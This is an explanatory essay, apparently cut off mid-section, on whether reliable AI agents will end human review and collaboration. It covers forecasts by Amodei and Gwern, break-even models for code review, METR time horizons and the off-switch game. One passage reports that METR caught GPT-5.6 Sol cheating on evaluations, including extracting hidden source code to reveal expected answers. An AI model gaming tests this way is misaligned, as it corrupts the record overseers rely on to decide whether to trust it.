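# Whether sufficiently reliable AI agents will make human collaboration unnecessary

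## What the claim says, and who holds it or disputes it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. People who give work to agents commonly stay involved by writing instructions, answering questions, checking results and sending work back. Some technologists expect this to end because, once agents are reliable enough to trust without checking, a person in the process will only slow it down. Their opponents argue that people have reasons to stay involved however reliable agents become, or that removing people is dangerous because the remaining errors are the hardest to see. The two sides often mean different things by "collaboration", which can range from approving a finished piece of work to deciding what the work is for.

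### One task and four human contributions

A manager at a company that bills monthly might ask an agent, in two sentences, to charge a fair amount to customers who switch plans mid-month. The agent would read the billing code, edit several files, write and run tests, and propose a change. A programmer would then read the proposal, and the change would reach customers only if she approved it.

Her reading is review, a person's check of an agent's work before it takes effect. Collaboration is broader and covers all work in which person and agent both shape the result, including the manager's two sentences and any question the agent sends back. Oversight is a person's ability to notice that an agent is going wrong and to stop or correct it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define it by the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene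 in or override what a system does. An engineer who can switch the new code off after the first complaint has some oversight without having reviewed anything. Review can also involve hardly any oversight, as when a programmer approves code without reading it.

Reliability is how consistently an agent does a kind of task correctly, and it includes how bad the failures are, which an average score doesn't show. For example, two agents might each get 99 out of 100 billing changes right. The first agent's faulty change crashes during testing, where everybody notices. The second agent's faulty change passes every test and then charges a few customers twice. The company should trust the first agent more, even though their scores are equal.

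People may do four things in this job. They may catch errors, like the double charge. They may say what is wanted, such as whether "fair" means a refund for the unused days or a credit on the next invoice, and whether the change may alter invoices that the accountants have already closed. The full statement of what is wanted, including limits and preferences nobody has put into words, is the specification, and a manager's two sentences are only the start of it. The programmer may do part of the job better than the agent, for example by finding a simpler way to store plan changes. Finally, somebody authorises the change and answers for it when a customer or an auditor complains.

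As agents become more reliable, making fewer and less serious mistakes, checking their work becomes less valuable, until at some point it is no longer worth the effort.

Reliability is less closely connected to the specification. A good agent can infer a lot from old invoices and past decisions, and it can ask when it is unsure. But if nobody has yet chosen between the refund and the credit, there is no standard by which the agent's choice could be correct. Whether a person can do part of the work better depends on their skill compared with the agent's. An agent can reliably write sound but dull code and still leave room for a programmer with a better idea. Removing that room takes a more capable agent, and greater reliability alone may not be enough.

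Reliability affects authority less than it affects people's other contributions. A good record gives the manager a reason to approve changes faster, or to approve a whole class of them in advance, but it does not settle who is responsible for them. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who relies on an AI system's treatment recommendations and must still review and authorise them, because the clinical decision remains the physician's responsibility. That requirement comes from medicine's rules, though, and people can change them. A company might accept liability for everything its billing agent does and ask no employee to sign anything.

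### Three versions of the claim

The most modest version of the claim is that routine review will end, so nobody will read the agent's billing change line by line before it goes live, just as few people check a calculator's sums. A stronger version is that the work will be as good or better without any correction, clarification or design idea from the programmer or the manager. The most sweeping version is that people will have no role at all, so nobody will set the aim, grant permission or answer for the outcome.

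One of these can be true while another is false. A company can stop reading code and still depend on people to decide what the code should do. People might also keep a role without adding anything to quality, because the law can require their signature.

Some people, most of them in software, already openly advocate ending routine human review. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents have crossed a threshold beyond which quality control no longer needs human code review, its main gate for five decades. Some companies have acted on the idea. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes the software company StrongDM, whose charter forbids people to write or review code. Its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, offers a benchmark for such a "software factory" of at least $1,000 a day spent on AI usage per human engineer.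 StrongDM therefore still has human engineers, but its rules limit the work they do.

Much of the writing against code review argues for a different kind of review. Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* proposes moving human review earlier, so that people examine specifications, plans, constraints and acceptance criteria instead of 500-line listings of changes. In the billing case, the programmer would read a page on what counts as a fair charge instead of the code. Osmani (2026) takes a similar position in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, but keeps more of the old practice. People decide on product intent, system design and the quality bar, and they still read code where automated checks break down or where a change might make the software harder to maintain.

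Code review also serves a purpose unrelated to the agent's mistakes. A talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair (2026) distinguished validation, which checks quality and safety, from shared learning, since reviewing a proposed change is often a senior developer's last chance to explain a design decision to a junior one. A perfectly reliable agent would remove the need for validation, and with it the occasion for this learning. The talk left open whether the learning has to happen during review. A team could surely arrange it some other way, but it will not happen by itself once programmers stop meeting to discuss code.

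### Collaboration as a passing phase

Fourati and colleagues clearly state the reasoning behind the stronger versions of the claim, though they reject it. If people take part only because AI systems are limited, then better systems will need fewer clarifications, corrections and interventions, and working together is a stage on the way to autonomous execution.

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026 he said software engineering was in a "centaur phase". He compared this to chess, where a player with a computer could once beat any computer playing alone. According to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley*, he argued that the phase may be "very brief". Axios took this to mean perhaps only a few years before AI systems outpace even the best human-led teams.

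Amodei predicts that centaurs in software will lose their synergy, meaning that a person and an AI together will no longer do better work than the better of the two alone. A centaur is worth having only while it has synergy. This is a harder test than augmentation, which requires only that the pair do better than the person alone. A programmer with an agent may outperform a programmer without one for decades after the agent begins to do better by itself. In chess, the rules define winning, so the loss of synergy largely settled whether a human partner was still useful, but a billing department would still have to tell its agents what it wanted.

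Amodei offers a forecast and an analogy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give an argument in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay from Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They accept that AI will augment workers in the short run, because its abilities are limited. In the long run, they write, systems that fully substitute for people will be far more competitive, so they will inevitably be created.

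Barnett and his co-authors use room cleaning as their main example. A cleaner with a better vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in each room, but if a robot can clean a room unaided, a manufacturer can build a thousand such robots and clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. The authors think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

Their step from "more competitive" to "inevitable" rests on a theory of history. They argue that technologies appear soon after their prerequisites do, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart. Societies can refuse a technology when a decent substitute exists, as the United States largely did with nuclear power, but have not managed to refuse one that gives a quick, overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. They don't count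 human cloning as a counterexample because its benefits would take many decades to arrive, so restraint has not yet been seriously tested.

I̶n̶v̶e̶n̶t̶i̶o̶n̶ is the wrong thing to lean on here.

The simultaneous discoveries show when a technology tends to appear, but much less about how people then arrange its use. The same billing agent can run with or without a sign-off. The cleaning example is also an easy case, because most people agree on what a clean room is. Even then, somebody has to want the thousand rooms cleaned, so the example supports the end of human labour in the task but leaves open who directs the robots. In a direct reply, *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects the determinism outright and holds that societies can practise differential technology development, which means deliberately advancing some technologies ahead of others.

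The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a more careful economic case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to a safety proposal to build AI systems that only give advice, like a map application that suggests routes, and let people approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that this arrangement will lose to systems that act for themselves, for two reasons. The one Gwern calls more important is that systems able to act will also be better at inference and learning, since they can choose, for example, which data to learn from. The other is economic and starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the share of total time that step takes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, better software can never make the whole system more than twice as fast.

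The law matters more as agents improve. Suppose a programmer used to need eight hours to write the billing change and a colleague needed one hour to review it. Review took a ninth of the total time, so speeding it up would have saved little. If an agent writes the change in ten minutes, the same review takes six-sevenths of the total, and even an infinitely fast agent would save only ten minutes more. Any larger saving has to come from reducing the time spent on review.

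Gwern adds that people who mostly approve an AI system's choices gradually lose the skill to judge them, and end up "correcting less than they screw up". Firms may also be under pressure to remove people before agents are reliable, since, as Gwern notes, a firm may gain by replacing a person with an AI system that is inferior in many respects but much cheaper or faster. The argument therefore supports the prediction that people will leave the process, but doesn't show that the process no longer needs them. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change, but insists that the pressure to remove people will always be there.

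### The opposing view

By 2013 the claim was familiar enough for four researchers on human-machine systems to list it among the errors of their field. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), a response to a US Defense Science Board report on military autonomy, gives as its fifth myth that full autonomy, once achieved, "obviates the need for human-machine collaboration".

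Bradshaw and his co-authors split autonomy into self-sufficiency, which is the ability to manage alone, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their operators allowed, but a failure would have cost so much that a sizeable team of engineers managed them closely. Bradshaw and his co-authors call this under-reliance. They call the opposite mistake, letting a machine act freely in a situation beyond its abilities, over-trust. Even a machine that is both self-sufficient and self-directed can cause trouble if the people around it cannot tell what it is doing or will do next.

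In the billing case, an agent that gets every change right is self-sufficient for that job, but it becomes self-directed only when the company removes the approval step. In everyday use, "autonomy" means both the ability to act without a person and the permission to do so. The claim that reliable agents "will make" collaboration unnecessary moves from the ability to the permission, which somebody has to grant. Bradshaw and colleagues say that only people decide how to delegate authority and bear responsibility for the consequences. Gwern's argument is best read as an attempt to justify the move from ability to permission, by saying that competition will force people to grant it.

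The four researchers grant that a good case can be made for minimising human involvement in some situations, such as some jobs in industrial manufacturing. They also describe NASA's Remote Agent, software for spacecraft on distant planetary missions, which engineers designed to work without people because signals from Earth would arrive too late to deal with urgent problems.

Elsewhere, the article bases its case for collaboration on the hardest deployments of the time: military drones, rovers, underwater vehicles and robots that inspect disaster sites. Human experts had crucial roles in all of these, and the article says they did more than make up for the machines' limits. The argument depends on that last claim, which the article asserts more than it demonstrates. Every machine was limited, so nobody could observe what the experts would have contributed beside one that was not. The article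 also predicted that machines would remain narrower than people in reasoning and adaptability for the foreseeable future, which has held up poorly. The distinction between ability and permission still holds, because it never depended on how good the machines were.

Their sixth myth is that machines simply substitute for people. A household robot that works "on its own" still needs its owner to set goals, monitor progress and step in, so the human role changes but does not vanish. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicts no human role at all, but a weaker one to Barnett and his co-authors, because the changed role may be much smaller and one owner might set goals for a great many robots.

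Recent opponents concede some of this. Fourati and colleagues sort the reasons for human participation by whether they survive progress in AI. They do not expect reasons based on AI's shortcomings, or on people and AI having different strengths, to be decisive in the long run. They give more weight to accountability and learning, which remain reasons as long as people value them, and the most weight to tasks whose goals develop only during the work. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, respond to the objection that collaboration is a temporary need by arguing that human effort will move from writing code to specification and evaluation. Mitchell and colleagues worry instead that long use of agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them.

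### Collaboration first, autonomy later

A position between the two camps objects largely to the timing of autonomy. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, June 2025) argued that human-agent systems should come before autonomous ones "at this stage of development", on the grounds that agents fabricate plausible falsehoods, they misread vague instructions, and existing law does not hold them accountable when they do harm.

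They also wrote the trade-off down. The utility of an agent system is

$$U = V \cdot S - C_h - C_e$$

where V is the value of a successful task, S the share of tasks that succeed, C_h the cost of the people involved and C_e the cost of errors, including damage to reputation and to society. The right amount of human involvement, h*, is whatever amount makes U largest. More involvement raises C_h. It pays for itself as long as it raises S, or lowers C_e, by enough to cover the difference. In the billing case C_h is the programmer's hour and C_e includes the refunds and the angry customers.

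As the agent improves, it succeeds more often without help, its errors do less damage, and each hour of the programmer's time brings a smaller gain, so h* falls. Zou and colleagues accept this, saying three times in their replies to critics that they expect the best level of human involvement to decline as AI advances. They describe the decline as a responsible path towards more autonomous systems. This is in tension with their abstract, which says that the most promising future does not lie in systems that take over human roles. But their argument is compatible with collaboration being temporary, and someone who shares Amodei's expectations could agree with it.

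The formula doesn't determine whether h* falls to zero. That depends on whether some part of S or C_e responds only to human involvement. The specification is the obvious candidate, since a task done perfectly to the wrong standard is still a failure. Authority fits the formula less well. Zou and his co-authors count clearer accountability among the benefits of keeping people involved, but U includes it only as a cost that arises after something has gone wrong.

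*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) calls collaboration a bridge to full autonomy and lays out four stages. In the first, people decide and AI advises. In the second, they share decisions. In the third, AI works independently in constrained settings and people review its work. In the fourth, called "Full Autonomy with Human Governance", AI works independently and people oversee it at the level of policy. At that stage, no programmer at the billing company would read the change and no manager would approve it, but somebody would still decide what the agent may do to customers' accounts.

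## Theory: how reliable an agent must be before review stops paying

The formula of Zou and colleagues implies that people should do less as agents improve, but it doesn't specify how good an agent must be before a programmer can stop reading its work. A smaller model that covers only review gives a threshold. Its dollar figures are invented and only illustrate how the threshold moves.

### The break-even error rate

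Let p be the probability that one of the billing agent's finished changes contains a serious error, and L the loss if that error reaches customers. Let c be the cost of having a programmer review one change, and d the detection rate, which is the share of the agent's errors that she catches. Without review, the company loses pL per change on average. With review, it pays c every time and still loses p(1 − d)L through the errors she misses. Review is therefore worth buying when

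$$p \times d \times L > c$$

and the break-even error rate is c/(dL). Below that rate, the company saves money by not reviewing.

Suppose a review costs $50, a faulty change costs $10,000 in refunds and lost customers, and the programmer catches 60% of errors. Reviewing a faulty change then saves $6,000 on average, so the break-even error rate is 50/6,000, or 0.83%, which is one faulty change in 120. If the change affects every invoice the company sends and a fault would cost $1,000,000, the break-even rate drops to 0.0083%, or one in 12,000. An agent that errs once in 1,000 changes is easily reliable enough to go unreviewed on the first kind of change, but errs twelve times too often for the second. The reliability an agent needs to go unreviewed therefore depends on how much a fault would cost.

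Long before AI, the statistician W. Edwards Deming taught manufacturers to inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeded the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through, and otherwise to inspect none. His rule is the inequality above with a perfect inspector (d = 1). The formula of Zou and colleagues also reduces to that inequality if review only prevents losses, because their cost of human involvement is then c and their cost of errors falls by pdL.

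In practice, the four quantities are not independent. As agents improve, the obvious errors may disappear first, leaving those that are hard to see, so d may fall along with p. Automation can make c tiny, as when software checks a mathematical proof. L depends on how quickly the company can undo a mistake. If it first sends new code to one customer in twenty and can withdraw it, a $10,000 loss might become $500, and the break-even error rate rises to 17%. A cautious release can be worth more than a good reviewer, as long as somebody notices the fault while only those first customers are affected.

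### Work that is not worth reviewing can still be unsafe

Suppose the agent's error rate is 1%, a faulty change costs $10,000, and a review costs $50. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves the company $60 per change, so she is worth paying. If she catches only 20%, she saves $20, and the manager is right to cancel the reviews. But the agent is no more reliable in the second case, and its unreviewed work still loses $100 per change on average. The manager might do better to improve the tests, limit the damage a fault can do, or not give the agent the job.

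Reviewers can also spoil correct work, for instance by "fixing" a calculation that was right. If s is the share of correct changes that a reviewer ruins, and a ruined change costs as much as a faulty one, review pays when

$$p \, d \, L - (1-p) \, s \, L > c$$

If s is 1%, the spoiled work costs another 0.99 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $99 per change, so review does more harm than good.

| Reviewer (agent errs on 1% of changes, each costing $10,000) | Loss prevented per change | Cost of review, including spoiled work | Total loss and cost per change |
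|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Catches 60% | $60 | $50 | $90 |
| Catches 20% | $20 | $50 | $130 |
| Catches 60%, ruins 1% of correct work | $60 | $149 | $189 |

High stakes don't always justify review if the reviewer sometimes spoils correct work. With a reviewer who never does, a large enough L justifies reviewing even a superb agent. But if she ruins 1% of correct work, the break-even error rate is about 2.5% at a loss of $10,000 and still 1.6% at $1,000,000, because the damage she does grows with the stakes as fast as the damage she prevents. When the agent's error rate is below about 1.6%, she adds more errors than she removes, as Gwern's overseers end up doing. This is the strongest case in the model for removing human reviewers.

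The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a ruined change costs as much as a faulty one. A reviewer who wrongly rejects good code usually causes a delay and some rework. If that costs $200, these mistakes cost the company an average of $2 per change, which hardly matters. The argument is stronger where the reviewer can act directly, as when an operator overrides a machine in the middle of a manoeuvre.

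A company can also review only the changes most likely to contain errors. Suppose the agent attaches a confidence score to each change, and the least confident tenth contains 80% of the errors. The error rate in that tenth is 8%, so each review saves $480 on average. In the other nine-tenths the error rate is 0.22%, and a review would save only $13. If the company reviews only the low-confidence changes, it gains an average of $43 per change after paying for the reviews, compared with $10 if it reviews them all. How well an agent's confidence scores identify its errors can therefore matter as much as its error rate.

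### How much evidence trust needs

Nobody knows p in advance, and the company has to estimate it from the agent's record. An agent with error rate p gets through n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, if the tasks are independent. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the company needs a clean record so long that an agent with a rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

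$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, taking logarithms gives n ≈ 3/p. For the break-even rate of 0.83%, n is 360 tasks without a failure, and for 0.0083% it is 36,000. If one task fails, the first number rises to about 570. A team that releases 20 changes a day would complete 360 in 18 days and 36,000 in 1,800 days.

The rule applies to all failures, but a company can count only those it notices. It records a silent error, one with no visible sign of failure, as a success. If the company notices 60% of failures, it needs 600 tasks with no noticed failures to establish an error rate below 0.83%. If it notices 20%, it needs 1,800. If it never notices some type of error, no number of tasks is enough. So a company that stops reviewing to save money also makes the agent's record less informative, unless complaints, audits or later failures reveal the same errors.

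Past tasks must also resemble future ones. An agent that has made a thousand changes to monthly plans without error has shown little about how it would handle annual contracts in a foreign currency. The record also covers only one version of the agent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a company would have to complete nearly 500 tasks a day to build a record of 36,000 before the next version arrived.

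A vendor with thousands of customers could overcome the shortage of tasks by pooling their records, which could cover more than 36,000 tasks in a day. A new version can also repeat the old version's tasks before anyone relies on it. But pooling doesn't reveal errors that no customer notices. It also weakens the assumption that errors are independent, because copies of one agent share the same flaws. A single misunderstood tax rule could produce the same mistake at every company on the same day.

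### Compounding over long tasks

The error rate also depends on how long the task is. The usual measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed with a stated probability. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task six times, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent takes, since the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

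The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for the shape of these curves. In his constant-hazard model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in every further minute of human working time. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, with the 50% horizon T as its half-life:

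$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

An agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. Ord suggests that this happens because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, the agent must succeed at each one, and it rarely recovers from an earlier mistake.

To find the length of task at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, set S(t) to 0.99:

$$t = T \times \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5} \approx \frac{T}{69}$$

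The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life T, and each extra nine of reliability beyond 99% (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a half-life of twelve hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

Combining this with the break-even model gives the half-life an agent needs. For a billing change that takes a person one hour, an error rate of 0.83% requires a half-life of 83 hours, and 0.0083% requires about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. These figures somewhat overstate the requirement, because a benchmark counts every failure, including runs that crash or give up, while the company loses $10,000 only when a wrong change looks finished and goes out.

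If horizons keep growing exponentially, the gap between 50% and 99% is also only a delay. Growing from T/69 to T takes about six doublings. Ord, assuming that horizons double every seven months, expected the 99% horizon to reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If they doubled every four months, it would take two years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced time horizons, found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same pace, every 207 and 204 days. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. Someone who thinks collaboration is temporary can therefore accept the whole compounding argument and add a few years to the forecast.

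### Whether the failure rate is constant

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the constant-hazard model predicts a factor of about three. So the agents they tested were less reliable on short tasks than that model implies.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

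When the shape parameter k equals 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that survives the early part will probably finish. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He put the typical k at about 0.6, which makes the 99% horizon roughly T/1,200 instead of T/69. The agent with a twelve-hour half-life would then be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person well under a minute.

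However, that number deserves little confidence. METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's Weibull curve, but Ord calculates that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's suite has 228. By the 3/p rule, even a perfect score on those 228 tasks would establish only that a model's error rate on such tasks was below 1.3%. METR cites the shortage of tasks as one reason it doesn't publish 99% horizons, and adds that a few broken tasks could distort the result at that level.

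A deeper problem is that these curves may not show how the hazard changes during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve's hazard can fall even if the hazard never falls in any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Average success falls by 28% over the first hour of task length, but by only about 7% per hour between the tenth and the twentieth, because by then nearly all the remaining successes come from the tasks with the longer half-life. The agent seems to become steadier as it goes on, although its hazard on each type of task is constant. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

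Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. If an agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, most of the variation lies between tasks. Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs and found no model for which they showed a falling hazard. For five leading models in METR's older data, the runs instead suggested that the hazard rises as a task continues, as it would if errors compounded. In the newer data, this result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The analysis also assumes, among other things, that a long task behaves like a continuation of a short one, which nobody can check without observing the same task at several lengths.

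The constant-hazard model still works as a rule of thumb for how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. There is no good evidence that hazards fall within tasks, and some weak evidence that they rise. Variation between tasks may matter more for the decision about review. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could tell in advance which third a job belonged to could stop reviewing some two-hour jobs long before the average success rate reached 99%. Otherwise, it would have to assume that each job had about a 50% chance of success.

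Cutting a job into smaller pieces may help less than the model implies. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. If so, a company that divides a half-hour job into five-minute jobs gains little reliability on each piece, and still needs every piece to be right.

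### Time horizons in 2026

In early 2026 the longest horizons grew quickly. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for the second estimate is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the model. The first published figures for Opus 4.6, in February, were 14.5 hours at 50% and only about one hour at 80%. That is a ratio of about fourteen to one, whereas a constant hazard would give about three to one.

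The 80% figure may be too low. METR (2026) reported in March that its logistic curve is very sensitive to how models perform on very easy tasks, where a few failures make the whole curve shallower. Other reasonable curves shorten recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthen 80% horizons by up to 100%. The estimates of how long tasks take people are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in those estimates as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of growth, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. Time horizons are thus better evidence that agents are improving fast than that any agent has passed a particular threshold.

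By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic setup. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Undetected cheating is a silent error, and it adds apparent successes to the record a company might use to decide whether to stop reviewing.

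In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In its title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that called for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. A time horizon measured on tasks that software can score is therefore a poor guide to an agent's error rate on work without a clear right answer.

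Inside AI companies, reliable horizons also seem to be much shorter than the benchmark trend suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than those OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam projected the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability, which may account for part of the gap. But a real gap is plausible, because METR designs self-contained, well-specified tasks, while most work inside a company depends on context and instructions that nobody has fully written down.

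### Consistency and other measures of reliability

A time horizon is still an average success rate, so the two billing agents with equal scores would also have equal horizons, even though one failed harmlessly and the other expensively. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what averages leave out. They borrowed four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether the agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes in its instructions and tools, whether its confidence predicts its success, and how bad its failures are.

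They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model did 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time. Over two years of releases, the models' accuracy rose substantially, but their combined reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks.

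Agents coped well with broken tools but less well with rewordings, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Their stated confidence came to match their average success rate more closely, but it became better at separating successes from failures only in customer service. On the research tasks, some of the latest models got worse at this. A company that wanted to review only the doubtful changes would need agents that can tell their successes from their failures. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the same problem the billing company faces.

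Error rates could have fallen a lot even though the reliability score rose only slightly, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. An agent that fails the same task five times out of five gets full marks for consistency, while one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36 out of 1. The second agent is better under the break-even model, since its p is 20% instead of 100%. The study found that agents' success rates have risen without the agents becoming predictable enough for a company to know which tasks to leave unreviewed. That conclusion rests on only two benchmarks, and stronger models have appeared since.

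Rabanser and colleagues reach a practical conclusion close to that of the break-even model. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, and still be unacceptable on its own. The agent must therefore be more reliable when the company removes the review, and a good record as an assistant does not show that it is reliable enough.

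### Code that a maintainer would accept

For programming, the closest measure to a reviewer's verdict is FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition. It measures whether a project's maintainer, who decides what enters the code, would accept an agent's change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Introducing FrontierCode* that correct code had become the minimum and that a benchmark should measure good code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task in that version was a real problem from an open-source project. Cognition graded the agent's solution with hidden tests and a list of criteria written by a maintainer. These covered whether the change worked, broke anything else, and followed the project's style and conventions.

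Cognition launched the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison that Anthropic published in November. In the break-even model, a 51% rate of unacceptable changes makes review worthwhile when the average unacceptable change costs more than about $160, assuming each review costs $50 and catches 60% of unacceptable changes. Many would cost less, since a maintainer may reject working code for clumsy tests or an unsuitable style. The benchmark also concentrates on hard problems, so the agent's error rate on routine billing changes should be much lower. Even so, an error rate of about half is far above the one in 120 at which the billing company could stop reviewing, and even further above one in 12,000.

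Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, got a similar result with its own office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the institute. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

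## Theory: what people still supply to an agent that makes no mistakes in execution

Suppose a later agent meets Epoch's standard, and every stricter one, and carries out each instruction exactly. If the manager asks for credits for unused days, every customer gets the right credit. The programmer would find no bugs in this agent's code, so in the break-even model her search for them would be worth nothing. But the agent could still issue correct credits when the manager wanted refunds, or make a change nobody had allowed.

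### Asking someone who knows what is wanted

The simplest model of why such an agent might still consult a person comes from AI safety research. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI system would let a person switch it off. Their agent is considering one action, whose value to the person is U. Its only goal is to benefit her, but she knows U and it doesn't. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or announce its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

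Suppose the billing agent is considering refunds on invoices that the accountants have already closed. The refunds are worth $10,000 to the company if it is willing to reopen its books, and −$20,000 if it isn't. From old records, the agent estimates a 70% chance that the company is willing. Acting alone is worth 0.7 × $10,000 − 0.3 × $20,000 = $1,000 on average. If the agent asks a manager who never errs, she allows the refunds in the 70% of cases where they help and stops them in the rest, so asking is worth 0.7 × $10,000 = $7,000 on average.

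In general, the gain from deferring to a faultless person is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The first term is the average value when she blocks every harmful action. The second is the best the agent can do alone, by acting or by doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative and is positive whenever the agent sees some chance of both benefit and harm. The gain shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain. At 99% confidence, acting alone is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9.

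Real managers misread questions. If this manager chooses wrongly 5% of the time and the agent is 99% confident, asking her is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20, or about 9.4, which is less than the agent would achieve alone.

| Agent's confidence that the company wants the refunds | Best choice alone | Asking a faultless manager | Asking a manager who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
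| 50% | 0 (do nothing) | 5 | 4.25 |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6.35 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
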